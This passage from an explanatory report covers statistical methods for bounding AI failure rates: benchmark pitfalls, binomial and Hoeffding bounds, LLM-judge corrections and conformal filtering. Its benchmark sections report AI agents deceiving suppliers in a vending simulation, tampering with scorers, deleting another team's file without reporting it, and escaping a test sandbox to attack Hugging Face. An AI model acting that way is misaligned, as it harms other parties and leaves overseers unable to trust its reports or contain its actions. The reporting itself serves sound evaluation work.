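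Compounding mistakes cannot explain all of that drop. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents may have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or a little over an hour and a half for Opus 4.5. METR's estimate is less than a third of that, so the model must have failed on short tasks more often than Ord's rule predicts. This matters to anyone who hopes to make a model more reliable by cutting work into small pieces. Most contracts would also need a success rate far above 80%. The ticket vendor's 3% limit on failures requires 97%, and METR's curves are unreliable at that level because they rest on too few tasks.

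### What developers choose to measure

Late in 2025 three developers released leading models within a month, and each promoted its model with a different measure, picking one on which the model came first. Google stressed that Gemini 3 ranked first on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 4.5 with its score on SWE-bench Verified, which counts how many real programming problems a model fixes. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 with GDPval, its own test, in which professionals compare a model's work with that of a human expert.

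People who vote on LMArena may prefer a confident, well-presented answer without checking whether it is true. SWE-bench scores a model by running tests on its code, so presentation does not affect the result. Neither score helps a deployer much in judging how well a model summarises.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, opens with gains in coding, agentic tasks, scientific reasoning and long professional projects. The results on refusals come later and are more mixed. In tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A single "refusal rate" would have hidden this, because a low rate can mean that a model is more useful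 to security engineers, to attackers, or to both.

A metric that counts only harmful answers has the opposite weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, another system card, reports one set of safety tests mainly by "not_unsafe", the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's content policy. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. OpenAI also warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, because it built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. Companies would probably be less willing to give such warnings about tests that make their models look better than they are.

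Task completion has its own problem as a metric, since a model may complete a task by breaking rules. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Over six runs, GPT-6 Sol ended with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. But all three deceived their suppliers. Opus made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. The final balance does not separate money made this way from the rest.

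The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures rule-breaking directly. One of its 17 benchmarks gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

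Cheating rates differed widely among the 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Grok 4.7, in 4.1% of runs, but made less money in the vending test. The older Claude Opus 5 earned more than either Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7 and cheated in 14.1% of runs.

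Some of these figures are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which is wide enough to matter to anyone writing 5% into a contract. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. A low rate on this benchmark doesn't show that a model is honest in general, since Opus 5.5 misled its suppliers in the vending test. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan measure, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

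Benchmarks can provoke cheating. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A developer that had looked only at the final scores might have thought that its agents were getting better at cybersecurity, which was true in a sense, and missed the cheating.

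### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also improve a published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused LMArena, then known as Chatbot Arena, of making this easy for large companies. They found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from users' votes, which a company can use to train models that voters like.

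Luck alone can make the best of many variants look better than it is. Suppose the 27 variants were equally good and chance moved each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied that any developer was free to test as many variants as it wanted, and that a released model goes on collecting new votes. New votes correct for luck, but they do not help if the company has found a variant that appeals to voters for reasons that have little to do with quality, or if it releases a different model.

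In its announcement, Meta advertised a high score for an "experimental" chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, but it released a different version for download. When the downloadable version joined the leaderboard, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model had been customised to suit voters, and changed its rules. Buyers can guard against this problem by tying any promised score to a model snapshot, the fixed and dated version they will use.

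The problem is older than chatbots. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, recall a research team that claimed a 10.2% relative improvement on the state of the art in 2015 after submitting 200 models to the data used for scoring, more than all the other entrants together. Norman and colleagues recommend benchmarks that developers can run privately while they work, instead of practising on the public one. This would help with honest mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a company from publishing only its best results. A customer can avoid the problem by keeping some of its own tickets secret and using them once, to test the final version.

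### Benchmarks that do not measure what their names suggest

An honestly reported score may still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks tried to measure concepts, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", whose definitions were vague or disputed. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many of the reported differences could be noise. Some benchmarks also failed to separate different skills. If a logic puzzle requires its answer in a complicated format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong will seem bad at logic.

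The review examined how researchers designed and described their tests, not how well the scores predict results elsewhere, so it does not prove that these benchmarks are useless. A test with a vague definition may still pick out the better of two models, even if both scores are 10 points too high. That is enough for a buyer who only needs the better model, but not for a vendor that has promised a level of performance and owes money if the model falls short.

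Agents have made benchmark scores harder to interpret. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of past evaluations for cheating. It found cases of what it calls "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task using information it was not supposed to have and would not have in real use. The task still counts as solved, so the score overstates the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Human reviewers confirmed each case NIST reported, but the search may have missed others.

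"Hallucination rate" may be the metric name that needs the most care, because it sounds like exactly what a customer wants. Norman and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination. They define it as a statement made without qualifying language that an expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. A trial with 64 questions about medicine and voting led them to think that experts should help write the test questions from the start.

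This definition differs in two ways from the simpler one, which counts any plausible but false statement as a hallucination. A true statement can count as a hallucination if its source does not support it, and a false one may not count if the model has hedged it. A vendor that promised a low hallucination rate under this definition could achieve part of the reduction by having its model add "may" to more sentences. But if a ticket asks for a replacement part and the summary says the customer "may want a refund", the employee who reads the summary will still start on the wrong task.

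## From a test result to a bound on the failure rate

Once a vendor and its customer agree on what counts as a failure, they have to estimate how often it happens. Suppose a reviewer grades 1,000 of the ticket tool's summaries, chosen at random, and finds a factual error in 20 of them. The tool failed on 2% of the sample, and the contract allows 3%. But a tool that fails more than 3% of the time overall will sometimes do this well by luck. To decide whether the tool has passed, the parties need an upper bound, the highest true failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the result.

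### The bound for passes and failures

The bound comes from calculating how often tools with various true failure rates would do at least as well on the test as this one did.

| True failure rate | Chance of 20 or fewer failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 18% |
| 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 3.3% |
| 4% | 0.03% |

A result this good becomes less likely as the true failure rate rises. The chance falls to 5% at a true rate just under 2.9%, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 2.9%. That is below the contract's limit, so the tool passes.

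These chances come from the binomial formula. If a tool fails on each ticket with probability p, independently of the others, any particular pattern of i failures in n tickets has probability pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) such patterns, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tickets from n. Adding up the results from zero failures to k failures gives the chance of k or fewer, and the exact upper bound is the value of p that makes this total 5%:

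Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to i = k.

A spreadsheet can solve this with BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k), which returns about 0.029 for k = 20 and n = 1,000.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. Whatever a tool's true failure rate is, at least 95% of random samples will produce a bound at or above it. This is slightly different from a 95% chance that this particular tool fails less than 2.9% of the time. To work out that chance, you would also need to know how often such tools usually fail.

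The test protects the customer better than the vendor. A tool passes if it has at most 20 failures in 1,000 cases, so a tool with a true failure rate of 2% would meet its promise but fail the test 44% of the time. A tool with a true rate of 1.5% would pass about 92% of the time, or about 99% of the time with 4,000 cases and the same 2% limit. A careful vendor will therefore either promise a failure rate well above the one it expects or pay for a bigger test.

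### The bound for scores

Some metrics give each output a score instead of a pass or a fail, such as the share of a summary's statements that the ticket does not support. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, matches the method to the metric: the binomial for passes and failures, and Hoeffding's inequality for scores with a fixed range. If every score lies between 0 and 1 and the cases are independent, the inequality states that

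P(true average > observed average + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 20 / (2n)), or about 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases. An observed average of 2% then gives an upper bound of 5.9%, about twice the binomial bound. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to hold for every possible spread of scores, including one where half the tickets score 0 and the rest score 1. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000.

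Many textbooks give a simpler formula based on the bell curve, which adds 1.64 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) to the observed rate p. For 20 failures in 1,000 it gives 2.7%, a little too low. Dobriban cites research showing that such intervals can be inaccurate with 100 cases or fewer. They are useless when a test finds no failures, because the formula then gives a margin of zero.

### When a test finds no failures

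A tool that passes every test case can still have a fairly high failure rate. If its true failure rate is p, it passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the probability falls to 5% when np is about 3. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

About 300 clean cases support a promise of at most 1% failures, and 3,000 support 0.1%. A promise of at most one failure in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean cases, or 5,000 hours for a reviewer who spends a minute on each. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the reviewer would need roughly 170,000 more clean cases. Demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, far more than anyone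 could fly in tests. Vendors that want to promise that failures will be very rare need other evidence, such as a rule that software can enforce on every output.

### Related cases

All these bounds assume that the cases are independent, so that a failure on one ticket does not make failure on another more likely. Test sets often break this assumption. They may include ten questions about the same document, or ten tickets from a customer who writes in a confusing way. Dobriban also mentions tests that run a model several times on the same input.

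The correlation between two results in a group, ρ, measures how far they go together. If ρ is 1, all ten questions about a document succeed or fail together, so 1,000 questions about 100 documents carry only as much information as 100 questions. If ρ is 0, they are as good as 1,000 separate ones. In between, each result adds its own variation to the group's total and also a share ρ for each of the other m − 1 results in its group. This multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the effective sample size is

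n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 questions in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 3.7, or about 270. An observed failure rate of 2% then gives an upper bound of around 4% instead of 2.9%, and the ticket tool no longer passes. The simplest solution is to take only one ticket from each customer.

### Weak groups behind a good average

As the example of the long email chains showed, a tool can meet its overall limit and still do badly on one kind of ticket. A customer who cares about long chains can ask for a separate bound on them, but if they make up 5% of tickets, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 50. Even with no failures among those, the bound would be 5.8%. By the rule of three, a 3% bound requires at least 100 long chains with no failures, and a random sample would need about 2,000 tickets to include that many. Deliberately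 adding more long chains to the test and reporting their results separately requires fewer tickets. The bounds also assume that real use resembles the test, which may stop being true as customers and models change.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

Vendors often write many prompts (the instructions that go to the model with each ticket) and keep the one with the fewest failures. Suppose a vendor tries 20 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 3%, just too high to deserve a pass. Each prompt has a 3.3% chance of passing the 1,000-ticket test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.967²⁰, or about 49%. This chance is lower if all the prompts run on the same tickets, because they tend to fail on the same ones, but it can still be far above 5%.

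*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example with real data. A small Google model sorted 120 support tickets using eight prompts, and Arawjo then drew 5,000 random samples of 20 tickets. Picking the prompt with the highest score in the sample would have missed the best one 43% of the time.

The winner's score is too good on average, as it is for the best of many model variants. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested systems that rewrite their own prompts and keep the best of several versions. On a separate set of 600 items, the gains were smaller than they had first appeared, by about as much as a model of random noise predicts. The remedy is again to test the winner on tickets that were not used to choose it, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends.

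The other solution, called the Bonferroni correction, is to make each test stricter. The chance that at least one of 20 things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So if each of the 20 prompts has at most a 0.25% chance of a false pass, the chance of any false pass is at most 5%, even if all the prompts run on the same tickets. In the ticket test, this lowers the number of failures allowed in 1,000 cases from 20 to 15.

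### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, turned these ideas into a procedure for choosing a prompt with a guarantee. They adapted earlier methods for choosing the settings of a machine learning model. The procedure works as follows:

1. The deployer writes a set of candidate prompts.
2. It chooses a loss, which scores each answer (usually from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst), and a measure of risk across all answers, such as the average loss or the loss on the worst 5%. It also sets the highest risk it will accept and the chance of error it will tolerate.
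3. It runs every prompt on a sample of realistic inputs and scores the answers.
4. It calculates an upper bound on each prompt's risk, with a correction for the number of tests.
5. It keeps the prompts whose bounds are below the limit.
6. It picks one of these using any other measure, such as helpfulness.

The deployer can use the same data for the last step because, with 95% confidence, all the surviving prompts meet the limit. The guarantee therefore holds however the deployer chooses among them. If no prompt survives, the deployer has to improve the model, collect more data or promise less.

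Zollo and colleagues tried this on a chatbot built on Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model from Google. They wanted at least 92.5% of answers to score below 0.05 for toxicity, with 95% confidence, and tested 20 prompts on 3,500 queries. The prompt with the best helpfulness score broke the limit on fresh data, while the most helpful of the prompts that passed the test stayed within it. The two prompts were worded very similarly. The first told the model to "share wisdom, and be friendly", and the second told it to spread positivity and be kind. The model suggested a bomb when it was given the first prompt and asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, but declined to help when given the second.

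The guarantee is weaker than this story makes it sound. It allows 7.5% of answers to be over the limit, and it gives no assurance to any individual user. It also covers toxicity only as Detoxify, an automatic scorer, measures it, so it doesn't cover insults that Detoxify misses.

In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues bounded the failure rate of a single prompt for writing code. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 5.5 percentage points with 500 test cases. A more elaborate bound that also uses the binomial distribution came much closer to the failure rate on new tasks. A vendor that has already tested its prompt can compute such a bound from those results, without running more tests.

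Later work has mainly tried to get more from the same data. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a method that tests the most promising prompts first and skips those that are probably worse than one that has already failed. In a test on 100 prompts for classifying film reviews, with a limit of 20% errors, it found shorter acceptable prompts than simpler methods did. But its guarantee is weaker, because it allows 10% of the prompts it approves, on average, to exceed the limit. The paper also covers methods for testing in batches that remain valid whenever the vendor stops. An ordinary bound does not remain valid if the vendor checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as the tool passes, because each check gives a tool that is over the limit another chance to pass by luck.

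*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares splitting the data with using all of it twice and accepting a penalty for choosing and testing on the same cases. Which is better depends on the number of candidates. For a choice of one prompt from 20 at 95% confidence, the paper's formula favours using the data twice only if a split would leave less than about 37% of it for the final test. A vendor that can set aside half its tickets for that test should therefore split them.

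Dobriban noted in 2025 that statistical wrappers of this kind were still mainly at the research stage and that mainstream products usually did not use them.

### When a language model does the grading

Reviewers are expensive, so vendors often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output. A judge can miss faulty summaries and flag good ones. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good summaries that it passes. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and flags 5% of the tool's summaries. If f is the true failure rate, the flags come from 80% of the faulty summaries and 3% of the good ones:

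0.05 = 0.80 × f + 0.03 × (1 − f), so f = (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 2.6%.

Out of 1,000 summaries, the judge flags 21 of the 26 faulty ones and 29 of the 974 good ones. Without the correction, the tool's failure rate would seem to exceed the promised 3%, mostly because of false alarms.

This judge classifies 96.6% of summaries correctly, but a judge that approved every summary would be right 97.4% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that when most answers are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate even if it can hardly tell good answers from bad.

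The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The vendor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from summaries that people have also graded, and a small error in specificity can greatly change the corrected failure rate. The failure rate is 1.3% if the true specificity is 96% instead of 97%, and 3.8% if it is 98%.

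Lee and colleagues' confidence interval takes this into account. In terms of failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + f² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − f)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] ÷ (s + c − 1)².

Here q is the flag rate among n machine-graded summaries. The sensitivity s is estimated from m₁ faulty summaries, and the specificity c from m₀ good ones. Grading more summaries by machine shrinks only the first term. With 300 good summaries to estimate specificity, the standard error (the typical size of the error) stays at about 1.2 percentage points, however many summaries the judge grades. If the vendor had ignored the judge and had people grade 300 random summaries, the standard error would have been about 0.9 percentage points.

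So this judge makes the estimate worse. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) work out when a judge improves a test of whether a failure rate is below a limit. By their formula, a judge with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99% to help with the ticket tool. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against people's votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). None was good enough to beat human grading alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

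The correction still works if failures are more common in the human-graded set than in the test, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both. A vendor can therefore collect faulty summaries on purpose to measure sensitivity. Finding enough of them in a random sample would take a long time, because only 26 in every 1,000 summaries are faulty.

### Combining machine and human grades

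Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in Science in 2023, usually makes better use of a mediocre judge and does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge flags 5.0% of a month's 40,000 summaries. People then grade a random 500 of the 40,000 and find 2.8% faulty, while the judge flagged 5.2% of the same 500. The judge's rate in the sample was 2.4 points too high, so the estimate for the month is 5.0 − 2.4 = 2.6%.

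The method can also be understood as an adjustment to the human result of 2.8%. The judge flagged a slightly higher share of summaries in the sample than in the whole month, so the sample was probably a little worse than average, and the method adjusts the human result downwards. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies this adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. If the judge is useless, the weight is close to 0 and the estimate stays close to the human result.

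The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. According to a formula that Arawjo gives, L human grades combined with machine grades for all N outputs are worth

L ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

human grades alone. In Arawjo's simulations, the human grades counted for about 1.5 times as many at a ρ² of 0.4 and about 2.3 times as many at 0.6. Below 0.2, the judge was not worth the trouble. The ticket judge has a ρ² of about 0.32, so 500 human grades would do the work of roughly 730. That is a real saving, but far from a replacement for human graders.

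Some current judges do worse. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers 68% of the time. If people and the model each chose the first answer about half the time, ρ² is only 0.13. On similar comparisons, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that Rogan and Gladen's correction gave intervals too wide to be useful, while PPI++ gave intervals of moderate width that contained the true value about as often as they should.

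Both the random sample and the correction are essential. Arawjo simulated a biased judge grading groups that did not really differ. With pass-or-fail grades, comparisons still found a false difference about 37% of the time, even when the judge's agreement with people counted as "almost perfect" on a common scale. More machine grades make this worse, because they make the biased result look more certain. The vendor also must not adjust the judge's instructions using the same human grades as the correction, or the judge will seem more accurate than it is.

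Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per system, but that is far too few for the ticket tool. Thirty summaries would probably include at most one faulty summary, and the method's usual intervals rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate with so few failures. For a limit as low as 3%, a vendor needs hundreds of human grades whichever method it uses, and the exact binomial bound on those grades is the safest basis for a contract.

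A judge may be more useful for deciding which summaries people should read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting this way and adding further corrections only if they prove worthwhile. The vendor could have people grade 130 summaries that the judge flagged and 370 that it did not, then weight the two results by each group's share of the month's summaries. By the usual variance formula, these 500 grades would give as precise an estimate as about 1,400 from a simple random sample. The gain comes from reading more of the flagged summaries, about 42% of which are faulty, compared with roughly one in 180 of the rest. But the 370 unflagged summaries would probably include only about two faulty ones, and finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

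## Guarantees attached to individual answers

An upper bound on the failure rate describes a tool as a whole. An employee reading one ticket summary knows only that two or three in every hundred contain an error, which doesn't help much in deciding whether to check this one. Other methods act on each answer before the user sees it, by deleting doubtful statements, offering several candidate answers, or having the model decline to answer. Most rely on conformal prediction, a technique from the late 1990s. It uses a calibration set (examples with known outcomes) to choose a threshold, so that future outputs have a promised property with a chosen probability.

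### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a vendor has 500 calibration answers and gives each one a score. A higher score means that the tool would have had to be stricter to avoid an error in that answer. The vendor is willing to let 10% of future answers fail. It sorts the 500 scores and sets the threshold at the kth smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Here n is the number of calibration answers, α is the error allowance, and the brackets mean rounding up. Since 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, k is 451, and the 451st smallest score becomes the threshold. A new answer is safe if its score, which nobody knows yet, is no higher than the threshold.

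To see why this works, suppose someone also grades the new answer and adds its score to the sorted list. If nothing sets the new answer apart from the other 500, it is equally likely to land in any of the 501 places. Its score is at or below the threshold if it lands in one of the first 451 places, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. This guarantee holds regardless of how the language model works. It holds even if the scores are bad, although the tool then deletes or withholds far more than it needs to.

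Statisticians call the condition in this argument exchangeability. Examples are exchangeable if they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This condition is slightly weaker than independence. A random sample of tickets from the same stream as the new one meets it, but last year's tickets may not if the company has launched a new product since.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the vendor might have drawn. The vendor draws only one, and if it happens to contain few difficult tickets, the threshold will be too loose. The actual coverage (here, the share of future answers that are safe) therefore varies with the calibration set. With 500 examples, its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, so coverage will usually be between 87% and 93%. With 5,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.4 points.

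A contract that requires 95% confidence, like the one for the ticket tool, needs a stricter threshold. By the exact binomial bound, the vendor should use the 462nd smallest score instead of the 451st. Very small error allowances also need large calibration sets. For an allowance of 0.1%, the formula gives the 501st smallest of 500 scores, which does not exist, so the vendor would need at least 999 examples.

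### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this idea to long answers, which often mix true and false statements. Their method deletes claims until everything that remains is probably correct. It needs a language model, a way to score the model's confidence in each claim, and a set of answers in which people have checked every claim. It works as follows:

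1. The model writes an answer, and a further request to a model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. One scoring method has the model answer the same question five more times and counts how many of those answers contain the claim.
3. Each calibration answer gets a score equal to the confidence of its most confident false claim, or the lowest possible score if all its claims are true.
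4. The quantile rule turns these scores into a threshold.
5. For a new answer, the tool deletes every claim at or below the threshold and joins the rest into a text.

Suppose a ticket summary states that a printer stops after one page (confidence 0.95), that the customer has changed the cartridge (0.85), that the printer is under warranty (0.60) and that she wants a refund (0.40). Only the last claim is false, so the summary's score is 0.40. If the threshold is 0.70, the filter removes both the false claim about the refund and the true one about the warranty.

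Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They checked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. These are the approximate results with the five-answer scoring method:

| Task | Answers with no false claims, before | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
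| Short biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The filter removed most of some biographies. The one about the historian Zamfir Ralli-Arbore kept only his years of birth and death and the fact that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia. The share of fully correct answers also varied considerably by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points when Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset into 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing. The variation was partly due to the small test sets.

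Filtering can remove a much larger share of the claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered medical answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. With a 90% guarantee and the same scoring method, the filter kept only 24% of the claims on average. Combining four kinds of confidence score, weighted to keep as many claims as possible, raised this to 39%.

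A filter can meet its guarantee by deleting every claim in an answer, because an empty answer contains no false claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studied filters for systems that look up documents before they answer, and found that answers can score high on factuality but be of little use. It proposes reporting how often the filtered answer is not empty, and how often it still contains enough to answer the question. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that search several times before answering. A contract for filtered summaries should therefore set a minimum for how much content remains, just as a limit on wrong answers needs a minimum share of questions answered.

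Filtering removes less useful content when a tool is already accurate. Suppose that 25 of the ticket vendor's 500 calibration summaries contain a false claim, and the vendor wants to cut the failure rate from 5% to 3%. The rule sets the threshold at the 486th smallest score. The 475 clean summaries all have the lowest score, so the threshold is the 11th smallest score among the 25 faulty ones. The filter only has to be strict enough to remove the false claims from those 11, and if the confidence scores are reasonably good, most of the clean summaries will lose little. But because the support desk's metric ignores omissions, a summary still passes if the filter removes the customer's deadline.

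The proof assumes that the last step, joining the surviving claims, neither adds nor drops a claim. But a language model does the joining, and it may introduce an error. A vendor could avoid this by showing the claims as a list.

Claims in a chain of reasoning depend on each other, so deleting them one by one makes less sense. For this case, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, developed CROP, which keeps the steps from the beginning up to the first doubtful one. A separate scorer rates how likely each step is to contain an error. The calibration procedure then chooses the loosest threshold for which

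(1 + number of calibration chains with an error in the part kept) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 chains and a 5% allowance, at most 24 of the chains may contain an error in the part that is kept. The steps within a chain can depend on each other in any way, because only whole chains need to be exchangeable.

In one example, a boy has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14, and the model must calculate what percentage of his cards are now water cards. It correctly counted the original cards and the remaining water cards but did not subtract the 8 lost cards from the new total. CROP kept the first two steps and cut the rest, and a second attempt starting from them reached the right answer, 33%.

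At a 5% allowance, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps in a set of arithmetic problems, while a method that accepts or rejects whole chains kept 95.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figures were 81.6% and 77.9%, but the margins of error were wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. A correct beginning is most useful to a system or person who will finish the answer, and the guarantee does not cover what they add.

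### Offering several answers

A model that answers a question wrongly may still answer it correctly if asked again. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) used this to build sets of answers that probably contain an acceptable one. The user supplies calibration questions and a way to recognise acceptable answers. The system samples answers from the model, drops some of them, and stops when a calibrated rule indicates that the set probably contains an acceptable answer.

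*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this method. The deployer chooses a procedure with one setting that controls how cautious it is, such as the confidence score an answer must reach before the model stops sampling more. The deployer also defines success, for example as having at least one correct answer among those sampled, and then picks the least cautious setting at which average success on the calibration set is at least (n + 1)/n times the target. For 500 calibration questions and a 90% target, that means success on at least 451, the same number as before.

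On TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, Conf-Gen met its targets with smaller sets than the 2023 method at most target levels. The older method calibrates each of its several filters on a separate share of the data, and the filters' safety margins add up. Claim filtering is also a special case of Conf-Gen, in which success means that every claim in the set is correct.

Success can also be defined by something other than the answer. In another experiment, a chatbot received ambiguous questions and could ask for clarification before answering. A language model rated how ambiguous each question still was, and the chatbot stopped asking when the rating reached the calibrated threshold. This guarantees, with the chosen probability, that the chatbot has asked enough. The user has to answer more questions, and the guarantee does not make the chatbot's final answer more likely to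 be right once the question is clear.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also tested an agent that carries out tasks on websites, such as finding a paper or reserving a hotel room. It succeeded in about 60% of single attempts. With fewer than two attempts per task on average, Conf-Gen could guarantee that more than 65% of its sets of attempts would contain a success. With more attempts, it could guarantee nearly 80%. This guarantee is a version of pass@k, so somebody still has to pick the attempt that worked. The paper suggests running the attempts in a simulated environment and letting the user choose one of the resulting plans, so that a failed attempt doesn't book the wrong hotel room.

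Sampling more answers from a model does not always lower the error rate enough to meet a target. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate the lowest error level that a set of sampled answers can reach, which they call the minimum risk level. It is the number of calibration questions with no acceptable sampled answer, divided by one more than the total number of calibration questions. If 75 of 500 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among 20 samples, the minimum is about 15%. Even a set that includes all 20 answers will fail that often, so a vendor can't use these sets to promise an error rate of 10%.

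The tests used six question datasets, including medical and financial ones, with five fairly small open models and 20 sampled answers per question. Answer sets generally missed targets below the minimum and met targets above it. Sampling more answers lowered the minimum, but by less and less. Stricter targets also required larger answer sets, although merging answers that differed only in wording made the sets smaller. A vendor can, and probably should, calculate the minimum from its calibration data before signing a contract.

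In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) add the label "everything else" to some sets of answers, to show that the right answer may be one the model has not produced. This makes it possible to guarantee any level of coverage, including 90% for a model that gets only 60–70% of questions right, but a set with this label tells the user very little. To use the label less often, the system devotes more of its samples to questions where another sample is likely to produce a new answer. It estimates this likelihood by adapting Turing's method, which uses the number of items seen only once.

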